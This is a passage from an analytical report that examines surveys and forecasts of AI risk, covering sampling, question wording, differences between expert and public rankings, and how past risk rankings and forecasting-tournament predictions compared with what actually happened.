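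The Forum, Allianz and AXA publish repeated cross-sections, which put similar questions to a new sample each year. So does AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who have published at leading AI venues. It asked them to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", for which the example was human extinction. These are the results for the worst outcome:

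| Survey | People who responded | Response rate | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 14% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 9% |

The median stayed at 5% through seven years in which AI changed enormously. But people tend to answer in round numbers such as 1%, 5% and 10%, so the median can stay the same while opinion shifts on either side of it. The mean fell by more than a third between 2022 and 2023. Fewer people may have held extreme views, or the sample may have been different, since AI Impacts expanded its survey from authors at two conferences to authors at six venues. Comparing only authors from the original two conferences would help show which explanation is right. About five in six of those invited didn't reply, so a small change in who did could also affect the results.

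AI Impacts also found, in both 2022 and 2023, that wording affected the answers. The median chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 5% each year. When the question specified that this would happen because humans couldn't control advanced AI, the median was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered each version, but a change of wording between years could evidently double the median and look like a change of opinion.

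A panel survey avoids the problem of a new sample by asking the same people again. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question it had asked the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in summer 2025. Panel members estimated how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results for the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

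About 74% of these experts stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% went up by more than a level and 11% went down by more than a level. The average rise of a fifth of a level therefore hides larger moves in both directions. The shift looks much bigger when measured by the share of experts whose most likely outcome was level 8, which grew from 38% to 53%. This is because a small change in a forecast can be enough to change which outcome is most likely.

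Panels have their own weakness, because people drop out. The panel began with about 400 experts and superforecasters, so roughly a third are missing from the comparison, and those who lost interest in AI may have been more likely to leave. The question also measures impact rather than danger. In the same survey, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, so a higher forecast on Silver's scale doesn't necessarily reflect greater fear.

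### Which series hold

| Series | Verdict on AI's place |
|---|---|
| Forum, ten-year rank, 2024–2026 | Stable |
| Forum, two-year rank, 2024–2026 | Probably stable |
| Forum, technology entries before 2024 | Not comparable with the AI entry |
| Allianz, "new technologies", 2021–2025 | Fairly stable |
| Allianz, 2025 to 2026 | Not comparable, though concern probably rose |
| AXA's experts, 2024–2025 | Stable, but only two rounds |
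| AXA's general public, 2024–2025 | Unstable, but only two rounds |
| AI Impacts, 2016–2023 | Median stable; mean unstable from 2022 to 2023 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's repeated question | Fairly stable, with a small rise |

These results don't show whether leaders, managers and specialists respond in the same way to new evidence. The Forum and Allianz both ran surveys in autumn 2024 and autumn 2025, with much the same year of AI news in between. The share of Allianz's respondents who named AI tripled, while AI rose one place in the Forum's ten-year ranking. But the Allianz increase combines the effects of new evidence and a new label, and a risk's rank in the Forum's survey can stay the same even if the scores for every risk go up.

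Better evidence should come with the next editions, which both organisations usually publish in January. If Allianz keeps the 2026 wording, its next result will be the first reliable measure of change in managers' concern about AI. For catastrophe itself, it would be most useful if the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panel the Wave 9 questions again. It first asked them only weeks before a summer of serious AI incidents, so new answers would show how far those incidents changed the panel's estimates.

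## Checking whether different groups rank AI alike

Two groups' answers can differ because the groups were asked different questions rather than because they disagree, and the same is true of answers from two different years. The best way to tell whether groups disagree is to use surveys that give them all the same questionnaire.

### Insurance staff and the general public

AXA commissions Ipsos, a polling company, to ask the general public and a group it calls experts about the same list of risks. For AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2025), 3,595 experts in 57 countries and 23,000 members of the public in 18 countries each chose five risks out of 25, based on potential impact over the next five to ten years. A first choice earned five points, a second choice four, and so on. AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2026) repeated the survey with 4,345 experts, 24,000 members of the public and a list of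 20 risks.

| Group | Rank of "AI and big data", 2025 | Rank, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, worldwide | 4 | 1 |
| General public | 7 | 2 |
| Experts in Africa | 2 | – |
| Experts in Asia-Pacific and the Middle East | 3 | – |
| Experts in the Americas | 3 | – |
| Experts in Europe | 5 | – |

The experts work in insurance and finance, and few are likely to be AI specialists. In 2025, 82% were AXA employees, mainly in risk management, and AXA counted all its staff as experts, whether or not they had expertise in a particular risk. Most of the rest worked in financial services. Ipsos' *AXA Future risks survey 2025* (2025) describes the non-employees as mainly clients and brokers, and notes that AXA sent out the survey link itself. The public sample came from a standing Ipsos panel, with quotas for gender, age, occupation and region.

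The label for the respondents gets vaguer as the results spread. AXA UK's *The AXA Future Risks Report 2025* (2025) accurately calls them "insurance industry experts", but Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2025* (2025) calls them "risk experts", and journalists may well shorten that to "experts". Someone who reads that experts rank AI above climate change could easily imagine a panel of scientists.

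In 2025 the experts ranked AI three places higher than the public did. The broad regional mix of the two samples probably doesn't explain the gap. European experts ranked AI lower than experts from other regions did, and Europeans made up 48% of the expert sample but 43% of the public one. If the experts had been spread across regions as the public was, AI would probably have ranked at least as high among them. Differences in the countries sampled might still explain the gap. About a fifth of the experts lived in Thailand, Colombia or Indonesia, where the public was not surveyed, and concern about AI was highest in Indonesia.

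The gap had almost closed by 2026. AI came first among experts and second among the public, who still put climate change first. Changes to AXA's list of risks may have raised AI's rank in both groups. The 2026 list was five entries shorter than the 2025 one, despite a new entry on social fragmentation, so at least six old entries were dropped or merged. The 2025 list had separate entries for disruptive technologies, the ethics of technology, and smart and autonomous systems. If any of those were removed, people who would have chosen them may have chosen AI instead. The rise since 2025 is therefore hard to interpret, but comparing the two groups in 2026 is still fair because both saw the same list.

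As with average severity scores, equal ranks can hide disagreement within a group. If 40% of a group put AI first and everyone else left it out, AI would earn the same points as if the whole group had put it fourth.

### Why AI ranks lower in Europe

European experts ranked AI 5th in 2025, while those in Asia and the Americas ranked it 3rd. The full regional lists suggest that this difference has an explanation other than Europeans worrying less about AI.

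| Rank | Europe | Asia-Pacific and Middle East | Americas | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Geopolitical instability | Climate change | Climate change | Cybersecurity |
| 2 | Climate change | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | **AI and big data** |
| 3 | Cybersecurity | **AI and big data** | **AI and big data** | Climate change |
| 4 | Social tensions | Geopolitical instability | Geopolitical instability | Geopolitical instability |
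| 5 | **AI and big data** | Financial stability | Natural resources and biodiversity | Energy risks |

Among climate change, cybersecurity and AI, respondents in Europe, Asia and the Americas all rank AI third. AI ranks lower overall in Europe only because Europeans also put geopolitical instability and social tensions above it. The war in Ukraine may have made those risks seem more urgent to them.

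In Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026), only 9% of experts who picked AI as a top risk thought public authorities were well prepared for it. In Europe the figure was 3%, so Europe's lower ranking of AI isn't a sign of confidence that it is under control.

Africa looks like the real exception, since AI ranked above climate change there. But only 128 experts from the whole continent answered in 2025, and three-quarters of them were in Morocco or Nigeria. In the 2026 survey, AI came first among experts worldwide, but Moroccan experts ranked cyber risk above it (Whitehead, 2026, *Moroccan Experts Rank Cyber Risk Ahead of AI*). The Moroccan result comes from only a few dozen insurance workers, so it is weak evidence about Africa as a whole.

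### What the two groups fear, and whom they trust

AXA also asked people who had chosen AI in 2025 what worried them most about it. The most common answer in both groups was that advanced AI would threaten human interests or rights (43% of experts and 50% of the public). Experts' next most common answers were that nobody can see how AI systems reach their results (24%) and that regulation is inconsistent (23%).

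That top answer is the survey's closest option to loss of control, but someone worried about a biased benefits system could have chosen it as easily as someone worried about human extinction. The broad wording may therefore partly explain why the two groups agree.

Experts and the public disagreed most about governments. Among those who had chosen AI, 11% of experts and 33% of the public thought the authorities were well prepared. The gap was nearly as wide for other risks. Ipsos reports 12% of experts and 32% of the public for climate change, and 16% and 33% for geopolitical instability. The experts had less faith in the authorities generally, so very little of the 22-point gap on AI seems to be specific to AI.

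### Leaders by profession and age

The World Economic Forum's survey also asked different groups the same question, and the Forum reports broad agreement between professions and age groups about the most severe risks. The differences it highlights in the two-year outlook don't involve the AI entry. For example, government and business respondents were especially worried about an economic downturn, and younger people were more worried about false information than about geoeconomic confrontation. Over ten years, environmental risks are the top priorities across professions and age groups.

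Two groups can agree on the top risks and still rank AI very differently. The Forum's two-year charts list only each group's top ten, so a group that ranked AI 12th would look the same as one that ranked it 32nd.

The groups are also small and unequal in size. The Forum counts every respondent equally, so the 495 people from business together have about four times the influence of the 124 from government.

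| Group | Respondents | Age | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 495 | Under 30 | 139 |
| Universities | 312 | 30–39 | 161 |
| Civil society | 169 | 40–49 | 324 |
| International organisations | 129 | 50–59 | 388 |
| Government | 124 | 60–69 | 203 |
| Other | 61 | 70 and over | 77 |

If every government respondent had given AI a ten-year rating one point lower, its overall average would have fallen by only about 0.1. Its 5th place is therefore poor evidence of what officials think.

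Small groups also make chance differences likely. Suppose that ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as in the earlier example about chance movements between years. The standard error of the difference between the government and business averages is then:

√(1.5²/124 + 1.5²/495) ≈ 0.15

Even if the two groups held identical views, their averages could easily differ by 0.3, which is twice the standard error. With 33 risks spaced evenly about 0.06 apart, that is a difference of five places. Between people over 70 and those in their fifties, it is about six places. The real margins are wider, because some respondents didn't rate the risks. So if a chart put AI 4th for officials and 8th for business, that would not be good evidence that the two groups disagree.

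### AI experts and US adults

A survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, is more useful for comparing AI specialists with ordinary people. Pew questioned 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 US-based AI experts between August and October 2024, and published the results in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Pew found the experts through lists of authors and speakers at AI conferences.

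| Answer | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will have a negative effect on the US over 20 years | 15% | 35% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
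| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |

The 39-percentage-point gap on AI's overall effect is far too large to be chance, and the wording can't explain it because both groups answered the same question. But the public's answers were less gloomy than the 17% suggests, because nearly half of US adults weren't sure or expected an effect that was neither mainly positive nor mainly negative.

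The comparison also depends on who counted as an expert. People who present papers at AI conferences have often built their careers on AI, so they may be both better informed about it and more inclined to like it. Among the experts, 63% of men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of women. That 27-point gap is more than two-thirds as large as the gap between experts and the public.

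Pew's experts were much more hopeful about AI than the public, while the insurance experts ranked it as a greater risk than the public did. These results can both be right because the surveys measured different things. The insurance survey covered only risks, so a person who expected both enormous benefits and serious dangers could not record the benefits. Pew asked about AI's overall effect, which meant weighing the benefits against the dangers.

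Experts in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel were about as hopeful as Pew's experts about AI's effect on the United States. But they thought an AI-caused event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage was much more likely than the general public did (62% against 35%). Specialists can therefore be more hopeful than the public about AI as a whole and still think a serious accident or attack is more likely, so whether they appear more or less worried than the public depends on the question.

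### The two camps among AI specialists

An average for AI specialists also hides deep disagreement. *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about their views on catastrophic risk and their knowledge of ideas from AI safety research. The experts fell into two clusters, those who saw AI as a tool people can control and those who saw it as an agent people may be unable to control.

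The camps overlapped on the general principle, with about 78% of respondents agreeing that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21%, or about 23 people, had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on or acquiring resources. This idea is one of the main arguments for expecting loss of control. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such concepts.

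Field takes this as a reason to explain the basic concepts better. That would help if unfamiliarity were causing the lack of concern, but the survey can't show that it was. Concern could easily lead to familiarity instead, because people who already find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it. The concepts also come largely from writers who are worried about AI, so knowing the vocabulary partly measures how much contact someone has had with those writers or their work.

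The Forecasting Research Institute's project with 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI was small, but it is a better test because its sceptics learned the other side's arguments well and still barely changed their estimates. They should have changed them much more if their doubts came mainly from not knowing the arguments. Unfamiliarity could still affect the views of specialists who have never encountered the arguments, and such specialists are more common in Field's sample.

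Self-selection could also have made the link between familiarity and concern look stronger or weaker than it is. It would look stronger if well-informed sceptics were tired of the debate and ignored the invitation, because the sceptics who replied would know less than sceptics in general. But if people mostly replied when they were either worried or unusually knowledgeable, the unworried people in the sample would know more than unworried people in general, and the link would look weaker.

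Familiarity probably explains some of the split and is partly a result of it. A survey of 111 people is too small to show how much of each is true, because some groups must be very small once respondents are divided by both camp and familiarity. A researcher could find out more by clearly explaining the concepts to a random half of a sceptical sample and comparing their estimates with the other half's. Other studies support the existence of the split, so it is more certain than the numbers from a single survey like Field's.

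### How wording can create a difference between groups

A question's format can change the size of the gap between two groups, and even which group looks more worried. In the clearest case, the general public's median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 2% to one in 30 million when the Forecasting Research Institute changed the format.

The tournament's superforecasters put the same outcome at 0.38%. Ordinary people appear to think extinction about five times as likely as superforecasters do if we use the public's original estimate, but more than 100,000 times less likely if we use the estimate from the other format. The superforecasters' figure is the same in both comparisons, so the reversal comes entirely from how the institute asked the public.

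Both formats may distort people's answers, so it isn't clear that the original is worse. In the original, people who rarely handle small probabilities may write 2% when they mean "very unlikely". The new format gave the odds of some rare events as a guide, which may draw people towards tiny numbers they wouldn't otherwise have considered. To compare the groups fairly, the institute would have to give both formats to specialists and superforecasters too.

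Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel predicted what share of the panel would eventually choose each of three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 as the best description of the world. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose the rapid-progress scenario. After a dispute in November 2025 over how it had reported this question, the Forecasting Research Institute issued a correction.

A predicted share of votes is different from a probability. One expert might be certain that the evidence in 2030 will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will call progress rapid. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone calls it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody does. Both would enter 23%, but only the second sees a real chance of unmistakably rapid progress.

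This also makes comparisons between groups harder to interpret. If superforecasters gave a lower figure than experts, they might expect slower progress, or they might expect the panel to be harder to convince. The same problem makes the earlier illustrative estimate of 4% to 8% for overall risk less reliable, because it used these figures as weights.

### Everyday dangers and global risks

The Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, runs the *World Risk Poll*, for which Gallup interviews people in well over 100 countries. Interviewers ask them, among other things, to name in their own words the greatest source of risk to their safety in daily life. In 2023, the most common answer was road accidents.

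Road accidents are not among the 33 risks in the World Economic Forum's survey or the 25 in the insurer's 2025 list, so leaders and insurance staff could not rank them, even if they worry about traffic as much as anyone. People who face busy roads every day are probably right to name road accidents when asked about their own safety. A global risk report leaves them out because it covers shocks that could harm a large part of the world at once, while road deaths are spread across many separate crashes.

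AI's absence from the top of the poll is therefore weak evidence that ordinary people aren't worried about it, because an open question about daily safety can give a very different impression of public opinion than a direct question about AI. When the same poll included a direct question about AI in 2021, more than a quarter of respondents expected it to mostly harm their country's population over the next 20 years.

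### Differences that remain when the question is the same

The disagreement among people who know the subject is the hardest to explain away. AI specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament answered the same questions, yet their final forecasts were far apart. The gap between the concerned group and the sceptics in the later project was even wider. Differences in wording can't have produced these gaps, but the participants may not be representative, so the size of the gaps in the wider profession is uncertain.

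AI specialists and the general public also differ in their expectations of AI's benefits, by more than sampling error could reasonably explain. The gap between their estimates for the smaller AI disaster probably reflects a real difference too. But the public's estimate for extinction changes so much with the question format that it can't be meaningfully compared with the specialists' estimate.

The evidence that insurance staff and the public rank AI differently is much weaker. Their rankings of AI were three places apart in 2025 and one place apart in 2026, and one place at the top of the list may reflect a very small difference in points. For the Forum's professions and age groups, only a large difference in AI's average score would be convincing, not a difference of a few places in rank.

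## Checking past rankings against events

A ranking can be wrong even if it stays the same for years and every group of respondents agrees with it. Checking it requires comparing what people said about a risk with what happened afterwards, which is possible for only some of the judgements in this field.

### Which judgements can be scored

A forecast can be scored only if it has a deadline and describes an event clearly enough for anyone to tell whether it happened. The dam engineers' forecasts of a deadly collapse by the end of 2036 meet both conditions. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the dam is still standing at the deadline, an engineer who said 2% scores 0.0004 and the one who said 40% scores 0.16. If it has collapsed and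 killed at least 1,000 people, they score 0.96 and 0.36.

A single outcome can't show who understood the risk of an AI catastrophe better. Someone who puts the risk at 2% a year expects a year without a catastrophe almost as confidently as someone who puts it at 0.1%, so each such year does very little to show whose estimate is better.

The chamber of commerce's severity score of 4.3 can't be checked against events, because no point on the scale stands for a number of deaths. Even after a collapse that killed 2,000 people, nobody could say that 4.3 had been too low. The World Economic Forum's present severity ratings have the same defect. Its reports up to 2021 are more useful because respondents rated likelihood separately. Risks rated 4 out of 5 for likelihood should happen more often than risks rated 2, even though the ratings aren't probabilities.

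### Two opposite verdicts on the Forum's reports

Szymanski, Lin and colleagues (2013), in *Failure dynamics of the global risk network*, tested the ratings in the Forum's 2013 report, in which over 1,000 experts judged how likely each of 50 risks was to occur in the next decade. The researchers searched news, academic articles and Wikipedia to decide whether each risk had been "active" in each month from 2000 to 2012, which gave them 7,800 data points. They then built a model in which, each month, an inactive risk could start by itself or be set off by an active risk that experts had linked to it, and an active risk could continue or end.

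To turn an average rating *L* into a probability, they first rescaled it to run from 0 to 1:

p = (L − 1) / 4

The chance that the risk starts within a decade is then:

1 − (1 − p)^α

The researchers chose α to fit the historical record. When they ignored contagion between risks, the best value was 0.91, and 1 fitted almost equally well. When α is 1, the formula gives *p*, so a risk rated 3 out of 5 has a 50% chance of occurring in a decade. The ratings could apparently be read as probabilities with hardly any adjustment, and Szymanski and colleagues called them a "nearly perfect forecast" of how often risks occur overall. A model that treated all risks as equally likely fitted much worse.

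The ratings didn't separate a risk's own causes from contagion from other risks. Adding contagion to the model improved the fit further and lowered α to 0.365. A risk rated 3 then has only a 22% chance of starting by itself in a decade, and any further chance comes from other risks. A combined rating is therefore reliable only while those other risks stay the same. If war makes an AI disaster more likely, for example, a peacetime rating could be far too low once a war begins.

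The experts were rating the decade after 2012, but the researchers compared their answers with the 13 years before it, so the result should not be called a forecast. Ratings based on how often each risk had recently been in the news would have fitted the record very well. Somewhat different ratings would also have fitted nearly as well. When the researchers randomly moved each average rating by up to one standard deviation, the fit changed by no more than 1%.

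*Multi-decadal analysis of major global risk assessments reveals consistent biases* comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. It analyzes the text of the reports from 2006 to 2024 and compares their rated likelihoods with historical shocks. The ratings consistently did not match the shocks for most categories of risk, and the paper's full title refers to "low predictive capacity". The text of the reports also gave more weight to economic issues, and less to environmental and social ones, than the survey answers did.

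The two studies could disagree for several reasons:

- One edition may have matched events unusually well, while a study of 19 editions also picks up the bad years.
- Szymanski and colleagues could stretch the ratings to fit the record, whereas a direct comparison has no such freedom.
- A long-running condition can be active for years without causing a shock. In the 2013 model's simulations, severe income disparity was active 90% of the time. Experts who rate such conditions as very likely will do well if researchers count active months and badly if they count sudden events.
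- Memory helps experts to match the past but may not help them to predict anything.

The last reason makes the findings compatible, because people who rate risks from recent experience will describe the last decade well but predict the next one poorly. The longer study deserves more weight on whether the Forum's ratings predict events, since the 2013 study could not have answered that question with the data it used.

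The links between risks can also be checked against events. In *Supervised Learning of the Global Risk Network Activation from Media Event Reports*, Niu, Korniss and Szymanski (2019) built a network of 29 risks from Wikipedia's daily news summaries for 2000 to 2014, linking two risks when events of both kinds belonged to the same story. Of the 170 links in the Forum's network, which came from experts, 121 also appeared in the Wikipedia network. About 94 matches would be expected by chance, because the Wikipedia network linked 224 of the 406 possible pairs. The risk closest to AI at the time, "adverse consequences of technological advances", had more links in the Forum's network than in the Wikipedia one. The experts may have been wrong about the extra links, or the links may have been real but not yet have produced any events.

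### Infectious disease before and after COVID-19

Infectious disease is a good test case because a pandemic began just as the World Economic Forum published its 2020 risk report. Knutson (2020), in *The World Economic Forum on Pandemic Alert*, notes that the report came out on 15 January and did not mention COVID-19. China locked down Wuhan eight days later.

| Edition | Rank by impact | Rank by likelihood |
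|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 4th | Outside the top five |
| 2008 | 5th | Outside the top five |
| 2009 and 2010 | Outside the top five | Outside the top five |
| 2015 | 2nd | Outside the top five |
| 2019 | 10th | Outside the top five |
| 2020 | 10th | Outside the top ten |
| 2021 | 1st | 4th |

The early ranks, for an entry then called "pandemics", come from *Global risks, the macroeconomy, and asset prices*. The 10th places come from the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2019* and *The Global Risks Report 2020*. The 2021 ranks come from Marsh, an insurance broker that helps to produce the reports. StrategicRISK overlooks the earlier "pandemics" entry when it states, in *The COVID-19 pandemic shows we must reduce our blind spots to risk*, that infectious disease had been in the top five only once, in 2015 after the Ebola epidemic.

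Tenth of 30 by impact was a fairly high ranking. The pandemic doesn't prove that the low likelihood rating was a mistake, since unlikely things happen. The jump a year later is stronger evidence of a flaw in the rankings. Part of it was reasonable, because a pandemic was already under way and people had learned how much damage one could do. But the chance that a new disease would emerge and spread can't have changed much in a year, and experts could have read about the likely damage beforehand.

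Rankings in other surveys changed in the same way. The share of AXA's experts choosing pandemics and infectious diseases rose from 23% in 2019 to 56% in 2020, and the risk went from 8th to 1st, according to Atlas Magazine's *Ranking of emerging risks in 2020*. *Pandemic Risk Climbs on World Economic Forum Regional Risks Survey* (2020) reports that the risk rose 28 places to 2nd in the Forum's separate survey of business leaders. MacDonald, Endres-Dighe and colleagues (2021), in *Majority of Fortune 500 Companies in 2018 Did Not Recognize Risk*, found that most of the largest US companies had also left epidemics out of the risks in their 2018 annual filings.

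By 2026 infectious disease had dropped to 27th of 33 on the Forum's two-year list, only three places above AI. The UK Health Security Agency, however, puts the chance of an influenza or coronavirus pandemic within five years above 25%. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that leaders have forgotten the risk, because the 2021 respondents were looking ten years ahead and rated likelihood and impact separately, while the 2026 rank comes from a single severity score over two years. Wars and trade disputes may also have pushed other risks up the list.

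Recent memory seems to influence the rankings strongly. Børge Brende, the Forum's president, wrote in 2020 that "it is human nature to feel most threatened by what feels closest". Armed conflict follows a similar pattern, and Shine and Atkinson describe its jump to the top of the short-term list in 2025 as consistent with past trends. Granados Franco (2020), in *15 years of risk*, partly attributes the rise of environmental risks to people's direct experience of heatwaves, fires and droughts. The article also warns of blind spots, though the one it identifies is the economy.

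Memory can't be the whole explanation, because swine flu became a pandemic in 2009 and pandemics were still outside the top five by impact in the 2010 edition. Apparently an outbreak has to be frightening as well as recent to affect the rankings. Some risks have also ranked highly before they occurred. A collapse in asset prices ranked first by impact in 2007, the year before the investment bank Bear Stearns failed. The World Economic Forum's *9 years of the Global Risks report* (2015) cites this warning, although an organisation looking back over dozens of top-five entries can expect to find some that came true.

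AI's rankings fit this mixed picture. No AI catastrophe has happened, which may help to explain why respondents ranked AI 30th over two years, but they still ranked it 5th over ten. The Forum's next edition will help test whether recent memory drives the two-year list. If it does, AI should rank higher on that list after the incidents of summer 2026, even if its ten-year rank barely changes.

### How the 2022 tournament's forecasts turned out

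Forecasts with dates and definitions are easier to check. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published its first accuracy results for the 2022 tournament, covering the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. The questions were about AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons.

On four AI questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

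| Result | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters missed by more. On the Olympiad question, the specialists' forecast gives a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' gives 0.95, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The four questions aren't independent, since a single burst of progress could raise every score, so the table is better read as showing one large mistake about speed than four separate ones. If the questions were independent, the probability of all four results would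 be about 1 in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' answers and about 1 in 500 based on the specialists'.

AI specialists may have forecast AI progress more accurately because people who work on a technology generally expect it to advance quickly, and AI did. Their record is therefore weak evidence that they are better guides to AI. In climate technology, specialists also expected more progress than superforecasters did, but both groups expected too much. The specialists' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, against $4.50 from superforecasters and an actual cost of $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, specialists forecast 0.60 million tonnes a year and superforecasters 0.32 million, while the actual figure was 0.01 million.

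Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. Yet individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a good reason to prefer a panel's median to any one expert's number, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

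The institute also divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the best near-term forecasters were not unusually worried or unusually relaxed about extinction. This doesn't show that both sides are equally right, because most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, and many were about slow trends or unlikely events, on which a cautious forecaster does well without special insight.

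### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Forecasts made since 2022 have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with the forecasts of several groups. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what the leaders promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

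Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In August 2025, Todd, a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but the score had reached 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters did correctly predict that AI wouldn't yet have a large effect on economic output or employment.

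Todd's comparison is less systematic than the tournament's results, because Todd chose which forecasts to compare and had publicly argued that human-level AI might come by 2030. The choice doesn't look self-serving, since it includes forecasts Todd got wrong. An earlier experiment, run between 2021 and 2023 and described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), also found that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH.

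Some forecasts were about right or too fast. The scenario *AI 2027* described an especially fast path to superhuman AI. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines forecasts for the end of 2025 by 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were too low on a cybersecurity benchmark (a forecast of 62% against a result of 82%) and slightly too high on a programming one (88% against 81%).

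Three-quarters of those 421 people gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to outperform humans at every task would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. So a group can be very worried about AI and still forecast its near-term abilities well. But those who expected such AI by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later, so again we can learn little from the 2025 forecasts about who is right in the long run.

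### From faster progress to greater danger

A forecaster who underestimates how fast AI improves doesn't necessarily underestimate how dangerous it is. A better score in mathematics doesn't itself harm anyone, and the same advances might help people find software flaws before attackers do. To estimate the danger, a forecaster also has to judge how likely a catastrophe is once AI has become that capable.

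In Wave 9, the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose an expert shares those estimates, gives 5% for moderate progress, and assigns probabilities of 28%, 49% and 23% to slow, moderate and rapid progress. The overall chance is then about 5.3%. If recent surprises persuade the expert to change those probabilities to 10%, 40% and 50%, it rises to 7.2%. Someone who accepts the conditional forecasts should therefore worry more on learning that progress was faster than expected, though even certainty about rapid progress would raise the estimate only to 10%.

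How much a risk estimate should rise depends on when the person made it. The 2022 superforecasters hadn't seen any of this progress, so their low estimates most need revision. They raised their estimates of extinction risk when the institute asked them to assume that AI could replace human labour. The Wave 9 experts answered in May and June 2026, when they had already seen most of this progress. High benchmark scores don't mean that the rapid scenario has arrived, because it also requires AI to match the best humans at physical tasks.

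The conditional forecasts have no track record of their own. Events have tested people's forecasts of what AI would be able to do, but hardly ever their forecasts of the consequences. The AI Digest's survey of 421 people, which Epoch AI analysed, is a partial exception. Respondents forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the danger that its models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The median forecast was 30%, and OpenAI raised the rating from "medium" to "high". Many respondents had doubted that models could give meaningful help to people without expertise. One event with a 30% forecast proves little, and a higher rating does not mean that harm has occurred.

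The next large set of tournament questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists, to which superforecasters gave 1% and specialists 9%. This will again test forecasts of how fast AI progresses. Wave 9's forecast of US cybercrime losses is more useful for judging danger, because the experts gave one figure for 2031 if progress is slow and a higher one if it is rapid. Once the pace of progress is known, the actual losses can be compared with the matching figure.
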